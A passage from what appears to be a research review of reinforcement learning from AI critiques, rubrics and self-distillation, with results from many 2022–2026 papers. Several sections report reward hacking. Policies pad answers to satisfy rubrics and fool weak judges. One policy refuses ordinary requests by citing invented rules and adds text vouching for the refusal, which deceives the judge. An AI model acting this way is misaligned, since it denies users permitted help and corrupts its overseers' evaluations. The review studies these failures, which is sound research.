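A more accurate judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, frontier models given the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. The group didn't test this explanation by changing the weights.

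*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to stop the policy from exploiting a rubric by removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises against the same list for long. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. But dropping criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before reinforcement learning begins.

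### Rewards for particular words

A rubric total applies to the whole answer, but a critique often identifies the words at fault. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, turned this into a reward for each token. GPT-4o reasoned about an answer, wrote a critique, and listed good and poor phrases that the critique supported. The group then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the same kind of critique and lists. Each token yₜ in a good phrase receives a reward δₜ of +1, each token in a poor phrase receives −1, and the rest receive 0. In its simplest form, the update follows the direction

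Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which makes the praised tokens more likely and the criticised ones less likely. The full method uses PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that also lets a token's reward influence the tokens before it.

In the incorrect train answer, the critic might mark "an hour and three quarters" and "16:25" as poor, and only those words would receive a negative reward. The reward shows which words the critic judged poor, but it doesn't include the reason or the correct figure, so the policy has to find "an hour and 35 minutes" by itself.

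Text2Grad solved an average of 66.1% of problems across four sets of programming problems. PPO with a single score per answer solved 62.5%, and imitation of revised answers, the approach that Scheurer and colleagues had developed, solved 62.3%. Text2Grad also beat both on summarisation. Its gain on programming depended on GPT-4o writing out its reasoning before marking phrases, even though none of that reasoning reached the policy. When GPT-4o marked phrases without it, the programming score fell to 59.2%, below the model's 61.1% before training.

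The phrase labels were far more reliable for code than for general questions. On code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the trained reward model marked as poor. On general questions this fell to 46%, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Omissions are particularly difficult to label because they have no words to penalise. In one of the group's own examples, the criticism is that a summary leaves out a key worry, but the labels penalise two phrases that the summary does contain. A policy could also, in principle, exploit the reward by lengthening praised phrases, since every token in them earns +1.

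### Does written reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Judges that give a verdict without reasoning can be easy to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school mathematics with judges that answered only yes or no. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of one policy's answers to test problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Many of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions, including one in which only the final addition was wrong.

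In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly compared judges with and without written reasoning. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. They then trained policies against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

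| Judge used in training | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b rate the final policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Yes |

Judges' agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, yet policies learned to exploit it in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation. Longer reasoning helped, and a judge that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict produced better results than versions that wrote about 40 or 200.

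But the policies with high scores had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b too. One of them, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules and then added text vouching for the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to guard against the trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, preferred this policy's answers to those of a Google model on about 90% of creative writing prompts.

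Written reasoning blocked the exploits that a stronger judge could detect, but the policy then learned one that worked on both judges. Copying the gold standard's reasoning may have made this more likely, if the small judges also learned its blind spots. The result means that a high score from a second language model, even one kept out of training, is weak evidence that a policy has improved. In this case, people discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

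Developers can sometimes predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied kinds of worthless answers that some judges accept, such as a bare claim to be correct. They multiplied how often the policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if a policy writes one kind in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 30% of those, a batch of 256 answers contains about three that are worthless but rewarded. A kind that makes up 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time yields half as many. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. Acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind exploited in only six of those runs.

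The policy almost never produced these answers naturally, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. The policy then exploited the judge only on hard problems. On those problems, a fake answer that the judge accepts is often the only success in its group of sampled answers, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. A flawed judge is therefore most dangerous where a policy rarely succeeds, which is also where ordinary feedback provides the least signal.

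## How can reinforcement learning learn from the text of a critique?

Reducing a critique to a score, or to marks on particular words, discards most of its text. Training can use more of the text by putting the critique in the policy's prompt, because a model can often write a better answer when told what was wrong with its last one. But critiques are usually unavailable after training, so training has to turn the policy's ability to use them into better first answers.

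A straightforward approach is to have the policy answer, receive a critique, and answer again, with GRPO rewarding both attempts. Song and colleagues found that this multi-turn training improves second attempts but usually adds little to first ones. The objective doesn't require the policy to learn from the critique's content how to improve its first answers, and the policy could still earn rewards if the critique were meaningless text. Song and colleagues proposed two objectives that train the first answer more directly.

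### Training on the revision without the critique

Let x be the prompt, y₀ the first attempt, c the critique and y₁ the revised answer. The policy writes y₁ with x, y₀ and c all in its prompt. Self-distillation then trains it to produce y₁ from x alone, with an update in the direction

(R(y₁) − b) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x)

where R is the reward and b is a baseline. If b is zero and the reward is pass or fail, this is the revision recipe that Scheurer and colleagues used, with failed revisions filtered out. With a baseline above zero, a failed revision also has an effect, because the update makes it less likely.

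GRPO would normally set the baseline b to the average reward of the revisions, but then the policy learns nothing when the critiques make every revision correct. Suppose one of eight first attempts is correct, and all eight revisions are correct after the critiques. The revisions' average reward is 1, so the advantage R − b is zero for each of them. Song and colleagues instead set b to the average reward of the first attempts, which is 0.125 here, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.875. The advantages are now all zero only when the revisions do no better than the first attempts, as when the policy already solves the problem without a critique.

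A further complication is that the revisions come from a policy with the critique in its prompt, so they are more common in the training data than they would be among first attempts. The standard correction multiplies each update by

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

which, with the first-attempt baseline, makes the update correct on average. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the product is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. Small differences between answers become enormous differences in weight, and a few answers dominate the update. Song and colleagues left the correction out. That introduces a bias, but training was more stable and accuracy higher than with either of two clipped versions of the correction.

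### Predicting the critique

Their other method trains the policy to write the critique. It adds the Critique Fine-Tuning loss, −log π(c | x, y), weighted by a constant, to ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning. Unlike Critique Fine-Tuning, it uses the policy's own current attempts as the answers and also trains the policy on rewards.

Song and colleagues partly explain why predicting critiques can help a model answer problems, using a simplified mathematical setting with fixed training data. If the model solves one problem in a thousand, it needs about a thousand attempts to estimate even one component of the reward gradient reliably. Those rare successes may also change the model's internal representation of the problem in only a few ways. But every failed attempt comes with a critique, so predicting critiques can change the representation in ways that the reward barely affects.

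After training, the policy can also criticise and revise its own answers without an outside critic. This further improved accuracy on the two tasks tested, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Large gains on puzzles, small gains in mathematics

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model's first answers, written without any critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. MATH500 is a test of competition mathematics, and AIME24 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For both math tests, they trained the model on a separate set of problems called DAPO.

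| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

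Both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500, the two methods got about 11 and 20 more answers right out of 500, and on AIME24, less than one more out of 30. The group suggests that critiques help most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they do for the puzzles. The creative writing results fit this. On stories like those in training, a language model judge gave self-distillation 8.80 out of 10 and single-attempt GRPO 6.83. On a broader set of writing tasks, the scores were 6.71 and 5.92.

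On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, ordinary multi-turn GRPO reached 0.950, so the special objectives added less than three points. The critiques evidently helped a great deal, since GRPO without them reached only 0.125. Perhaps they helped the model start solving a task it had almost never solved, and the skill carried over to first attempts because the same weights produce first and later attempts. But that doesn't explain why nothing similar happened on Shortest Path, where the untrained model also failed more than 96% of the time.

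To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the group replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the model's previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With multi-turn GRPO, the change made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, which is expected if that method transfers little from the critiques to first answers. So the policy does learn from the critique's explanation through self-distillation, although some of what it learns may come from the knowledge of a critic about 30 times its size.

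### Scoring the original answer again with feedback in the prompt

Writing a revision for every attempt takes a lot of computation. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method that avoids this, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

1. The policy answers a prompt x with an answer y.
2. A program or a judge returns feedback f, such as an error message.
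3. The same model calculates how likely each possible next token would have been, at every position in y, if f had been in the prompt.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities without f towards those with f.

The loss is

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where the dot stands for all possible next tokens, and training holds the distribution with f fixed. In effect, each possible token a at position t receives its own advantage:

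Aₜ(a) = log [ π(a | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(a | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The incorrect train answer converted 95 minutes to "an hour and three quarters". Suppose that after "an hour and" the policy gives "three" a probability of 0.6 and "35" a probability of 0.2. When the prompt includes a critique with the right conversion, these probabilities become 0.05 and 0.9. The advantages are log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, for "three", and log(0.9/0.2), or about +1.5, for "35". Text2Grad could only penalise the wrong words, but SDPO also makes the correct figure more likely, even though the policy never wrote it.

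Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on programming, with feedback from running the code instead of from an AI critic. The prompt for re-scoring contained error messages or failed tests, plus a successful solution if another attempt in the same group had produced one. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both, so the error output helped even when solutions were included.

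SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails, as long as the feedback is more than just "wrong". When applied to very hard problems one at a time, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The method depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt, and small models are worse at this. SDPO beat GRPO only slightly on the smaller Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixing the two kinds of advantage, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably but made stronger models slightly worse. The copy of the model that does the re-scoring also has to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the policy, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. Freezing it gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly gave 50.6%.

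### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

A weakness of SDPO's programming test was that it used the same problems for training and testing, and only some of the test cases were new. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems in half, trained three models on one half and tested them on the other. Over 200 steps, GRPO raised accuracy on the unseen problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO's original gains were real for the training problems, including their hidden test cases. But Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods at 80 steps, and on the two Qwen3 models GRPO overtook SDPO even on those problems after about 160 steps.

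The same pattern appeared in science questions. SDPO and GRPO reached similar average accuracy in the subject used for training, but SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found little forgetting after SDPO, but they trained their models on programming and tested them on general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction following.

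Adhinarta and colleagues also re-examined On-Policy Self-Distillation, a related method that puts a reference solution in the prompt of the re-scoring model. That model also ran in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, while the policy learned to answer without that mode. The method raised the policy's average accuracy on three mathematics contests from 19.3% to 33.1%. But accuracy reached 33.2% when the reference solution was for a different problem, and 44.6% when there was no solution at all. The policy had learned to reason at length and had gained nothing from the solution. This is why the "correct or incorrect" test by Song and colleagues makes their result more convincing, though swapping in the critique of another answer would have been a stricter control.

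Mathematics has generally been difficult for SDPO, and Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* A model with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to express doubt. They counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 100 problems. The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer without help, and 8.8 with the full solution in its prompt. SDPO trains the policy to imitate this confidence without the information that justified it, so the policy stops checking its work. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40% in relative terms with SDPO, and rose slightly with GRPO.

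In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues found that correct training examples don't prevent this. They fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, and its AIME accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After training on 800 correct answers written without help, its accuracy was 51.0%.

Two other groups saw SDPO fail in mathematics. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant at two model sizes, and validation performance got worse in long runs. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied SDPO to a Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained, and its score fell to zero within 20 steps.

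Most of these failures occurred when the prompt contained a complete solution. When Kim and colleagues removed the solution's reasoning and kept only its final write-up, the model expressed almost as much doubt as it did without help, and SDPO did less damage. A critique that points out an error without solving the problem might therefore be safer than a full solution, but none of these experiments tested AI-written critiques.

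### When feedback adds nothing

Detailed feedback can also fail to help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) used a version of SDPO to adapt a 120-billion-parameter model to writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. When the re-scoring prompt included execution feedback, such as errors and running times, 26.3% of the kernels were both correct and faster than a reference program, compared with 30.4% for self-distillation from the prompt alone.

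The experiment covered only five tasks and three runs, and scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%. Adaptation with feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower than adaptation without it in all three runs, so feedback is unlikely to have helped much here. But the adaptation itself accomplished little. In one run, the model scored 37.5% before adaptation, 35.6% after adaptation with feedback and 38.8% after adaptation without it.

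Barnes suggests that written feedback is redundant when a task already provides a finely graded reward, here the speed of the program. That explanation is hard to assess from this comparison, because the self-distillation update replaced the reward-based one. Alternatively, there may have been few mistakes to explain. The model had already trained on 80 similar tasks until 98.4% of its kernels were correct, and an error message doesn't show how to make a correct program faster.

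### How a step towards a better policy can make things worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that moving a policy towards the same model given feedback does not always improve the policy, even when the feedback is good and the update is idealised. SDPO assumes that it does whenever the feedback makes the model better.

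Their argument uses the example of a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect. The last two columns show the values after a small step with SDPO's objective and after a small step with DistIL, the group's alternative.

| Answer | Reward | Policy | Policy with feedback | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
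| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 15% | 45% | 20% | 18% |
| Average reward | | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.438 | 0.458 |

Feedback raises the average reward from 0.450 to 0.525, but the SDPO step lowers it to 0.438. This step multiplies each answer's probability by a small power (here 0.1) of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The mediocre answer loses 7.5 percentage points. Most of them go to the bad answer, because it started three times as likely as the excellent one and has a similar multiplier. The DistIL step moves each probability a tenth of the way towards its value with feedback. It also takes 7.5 points from the mediocre answer but gives most of them to the excellent one.

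Agrawal and colleagues identified another fault in how SDPO assigns credit. SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities at each token and treats the text before that token as given. It therefore doesn't penalize an early decision for leading to a passage where the feedback would have greatly changed the probabilities. In one of their examples, a policy makes two choices in a row, and feedback matters only after one of the possible first choices. SDPO's update never changes the first choice, and the policy settles at an average reward of 1/3. An update that accounts for the later disagreement between the two sets of probabilities reaches 2/5.

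DistIL corrects both faults. It replaces SDPO's loss with the cross-entropy

−Σₜ Σₐ π(a | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log π(a | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where a runs over possible next tokens, and it adds a term that penalises each token for the disagreement that follows it. Under idealised assumptions, a small step then changes the average reward by the size of the step times the advantage that feedback gives, so good feedback always helps. In the table, that is 0.1 × 0.075, or 0.0075. By the same formula, feedback that makes the model worse on average also makes the policy worse.

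With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DistIL scored 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. Its average across four sciences was 76.1% after five hours of training, against 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better version of GRPO. The programming comparison again used the same problems for training and testing, so it doesn't show that DistIL avoids SDPO's trouble with new problems. A mathematics test is more informative because its training and test problems were separate. The models trained on 738 problems that were too hard for them to solve even once, with full solutions as feedback. GRPO left accuracy unchanged, as expected, while DistIL gave the best results on most benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with the larger one.

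The fault that the proofs describe may also occur in practice. Adhinarta and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each method's update matched the direction that would raise the reward on unseen programming problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. For the other two models, SDPO's score was positive but close to zero, and lower than GRPO's.

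Feedback quality matters more when the feedback comes from people in ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applied SDPO to real chats, using each user's next message as feedback on the model's answer. It reports better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without losses elsewhere. But users are sometimes wrong, and SDPO's loss includes no reward that could reveal their mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. The self-distillation method of Song and colleagues offers some protection, because a revision that follows bad advice and fails gets a negative advantage, but this requires a reliable reward.

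### Adding revised answers to a GRPO group

A simpler way to combine critiques with rewards is to keep GRPO's update mostly unchanged and change the answers in the group. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has the policy revise its answers using critiques, then trains it on the original and revised answers together. The critiques can be a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, or a step-by-step analysis of the errors.

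*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) extends this idea in a method called GOLF. While Critique-GRPO revises an answer using outside criticism of it, GOLF puts all the failed answers to a prompt, with their critiques, into a single revision prompt, so that the policy can combine the good parts of several attempts. If no original answer succeeded but a revision did, the revision replaces a randomly chosen failure. Because GOLF doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the successful revision in a group of eight then has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. Plain GRPO would have had no signal from the original group. GOLF also rewards the policy for revising well, which should make later revisions better.

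The group trained models on 7,500 chat prompts, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model provided both scores and critiques. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GOLF averaged 50.19 over six measures of chat and writing quality, compared with 40.92 for Critique-GRPO. Nearly half of that lead comes from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length, on which GOLF scored 69.67 and Critique-GRPO 43.31. On Qwen3-8B the gap was much smaller, with GOLF averaging 69.26 and Critique-GRPO 66.96. GPT-4o judged all of these tests, so exploits that work on both Qwen and GPT-4o may have raised the scores.

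GOLF still needs at least one revision to succeed, so like the revision recipe it can't use critiques on problems where every revision fails.

### Critiques of single steps in a long task

For an agent that takes many steps, a critique of the final result may come too late to show which step was at fault. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, trained a critic to comment on each action by predicting what it will lead to. The critic first writes a short summary of the likely future. Its training target combines what actually happened at the next step with its own summary of what should follow, so it can learn from single steps without seeing whole episodes. It then turns its prediction into a critique, the policy revises its action, and training makes the revised action a′ more likely in the original situation s:

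loss = −log π(a′ | s)

One model plays every role, with different prompts, so the critiques don't bring in knowledge from a stronger model.

The method's advantage over other methods was largest on tasks with many steps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it completed 42% of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, compared with 32% for GRPO and 24% for a variant of SDPO whose feedback consisted of four other attempts. In the game of twenty questions, it won 26.0% of games, compared with 18.4% for GRPO and 10.4% for the SDPO variant. On mathematics problems, which the agent answers in a single step, it scored 56.2%, slightly below the SDPO variant's 57.1%.

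The experiments also compared two uses of the critic's text. In one, the policy sampled several actions and learned the one that the critic rated highest, so the text served only to rank them. In the other, the policy used the critique to revise its action. The ranking version completed 29% of the retail tasks, compared with 42% for the revision version. With a 32-billion-parameter model the difference was smaller, 51% to 56%. With this larger model, the written critic explained 33% of the variation in outcomes on the retail tasks, while a critic trained to predict a number explained 41%, so the written critic's advantage seems to come from describing what the policy should change rather than from better predictions.

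## How reliable are AI critics, and how are they trained?

A policy that learns from the text of a critique can also learn the critic's mistakes. A good critique finds the real faults in an answer, invents none, puts the serious ones first, and leads to a better revision. A critique can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Suppose a recipe for four people uses 200 g of rice and 2 eggs. A user asks for quantities for six and mentions that one guest is allergic to peanuts. The policy's answer lists 300 g of rice, 4 eggs and a topping of chopped peanuts. The rice is right, but the dish needs only 3 eggs, and the topping is dangerous for the allergic guest.

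| Critique | Finds both faults? | Invents none? | Puts the peanuts first? | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use 3 eggs, not 4." | No | Yes | No | Still dangerous |
| "Use 350 g of rice and 3 eggs. The peanuts are also a problem for your guest." | Yes | No | No | Safe, but with too much rice |
| "This dish could harm your guest." | No | Yes | Yes | Safe only if the policy works out why |
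| "The answer is 300 g of rice, 3 eggs and no topping." | No, it explains nothing | Yes | No | Correct |

Researchers score the first test by recall, the share of real faults that a critic reports, and the second by precision, the share of reported faults that are real.

### Critics that help people find faults

OpenAI first built critics to help human labellers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on human critiques of summaries. Labellers who could see eight of the model's critiques reported about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. They might have accepted some false critiques, so the group also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary's author considered about the same share of their critiques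 valid (71% with help, 73% without).

The group then tested whether a model states every fault it can recognise. They had the model choose the better of two answers by estimating how likely each was to contain a flaw. They also had it write a critique of each answer, and a person chose between the answers by the severity of the faults described. In summarisation, using the model's estimates led to better choices than using its critiques, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

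Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. But a model can guess from writing style that a summary is poor without recognising any particular fault, which may explain part of the gap. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that an examiner could recover from a model's internal states from information that shapes the model's judgments of its own conclusions. A probe may therefore detect an error that never appears in a critique.

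McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT to review code. They used the usual preference recipe, but contractors find it hard to compare critiques when they don't know what is wrong with the code. The group therefore had them plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
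2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

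CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the paid reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critics also invented more bugs than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and an invented one. The group controlled this trade-off by sampling 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

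reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 1.5 and covers two passages, while a second scores 0.9 and covers five. With λ at 0.1, the first ranks higher, by 1.7 to 1.4. With λ at 0.3, the second ranks higher, by 2.4 to 2.1. The group couldn't say which λ is best for training a policy, because finding out would take a separate training run for each value.

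Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people working alone. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. About three quarters of the critic's reports therefore did not reveal a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a confident critique may have swayed some contractors. The researchers did not train a policy on the improved labels, so the benefit to training remained an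 assumption.

### Rewarding the critic for a better revision

A critic can also earn its reward from what happens after the critique. In an early version, *RL4F* (2023), GPT-3 revised an answer using the critic's comment, and the quality of the revision determined the critic's reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to programming with a method called CTRL:

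1. A fixed model writes a program y₀ for a problem x.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the program.
3. The fixed model writes one revision y₁ for each critique, and a computer runs the tests.
4. GRPO makes the critiques that led to passing programs more likely.

The critic Q is trained to maximise the average of

R(y₁), with c sampled from Q(· | x, y₀) and y₁ from π(· | x, y₀, c)

where R is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

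The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Feedback for the revision | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Test results alone | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
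| Self-critique written after seeing test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| CTRL critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

The CTRL critic, built on the same Qwen model, also raised the stronger GPT-4o from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, however, it helped GPT-4o less than the untrained Qwen model did. GPT-4o improved from 32.32% to 33.39% with the CTRL critic and to 35.36% with the untrained model.

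A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique's quality, because a model may fix its program despite useless advice or fail to follow good advice. If the model has a 20% chance of succeeding after a worthless critique, that critique gets the full reward one time in five. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reduces this noise by sampling several revisions for each critique and basing the reward on how many are correct.

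More samples don't help if the reward trains the wrong behavior. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that critics rewarded only for correct revisions became too cautious. They encouraged the policy to keep its answer, which protected correct answers but left many wrong ones unfixed. When the group then tried a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a correct one, critics became too aggressive, and the policy abandoned more correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

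Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. It first earns a reward only for saying correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second stage, it maximises

R(y₁) + β₁ · V − β₂ · KL

where V is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and the KL penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. They report gains of 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on others for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the revision. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, adds that feedback earns nothing unless it produces a visible improvement, which discourages generic advice.

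A critic can also become outdated as the policy learns and starts making different mistakes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic and policy together. In a simulated online shop and a set of simulated science tasks, revising with the critic's help improved results more than trying again with the same amount of computation. The advantage was greatest late in training.

### When the critic hands over the answer

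A critic can earn a reward for correct revisions without explaining anything. The last critique in the recipe example would earn the full reward, although it never mentions the allergy. When a critic can solve a problem, stating the solution may be easier than diagnosing the error. A critique that only states the solution gives a person little help in checking the answer, and the critic can't write one for a problem it can't solve. *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark that scores critiques by the corrections they produce, could in principle reward the same shortcut.

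The evidence on whether CTRL's critic did this is mixed. Revised programs resembled the originals less with the CTRL critic than with self-critique (average similarity of 0.31 versus 0.48). *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* interprets this as a willingness to recommend major changes, but a critic that dictated new programs would produce the same pattern. However, the critic also helped GPT-4o, which solved far more of these problems than the critic's own starting model, so it is less likely that the critic was only passing on complete solutions.

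*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how much a critique and the correct final answer each help a student model learn. A 4-billion-parameter teacher listed the errors in a smaller student's mathematics solution, with a short fix for each. The student rewrote the solution from the last error onwards while seeing both the critique and the answer, then learned from the rewrite without seeing either. Removing the answer from this feedback lowered the student's average accuracy by 0.85 points, while removing only the critique lowered it by 5.90 points, to below the result of ordinary training with the teacher. This is probably because a student that sees only the answer reaches it without a valid derivation, and then learns to do the same.

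*In-Place Feedback* (2025) guards against this by masking any part of the feedback that reveals the correct answer, but the critic can still give every step that leads to it.

### Can a model usefully criticise itself?

A model's critique of its own answer comes from the same weights as the answer. Without new evidence, the critique can't contain a fact that the model lacked. This suggests that self-critique provides no information that training could use.

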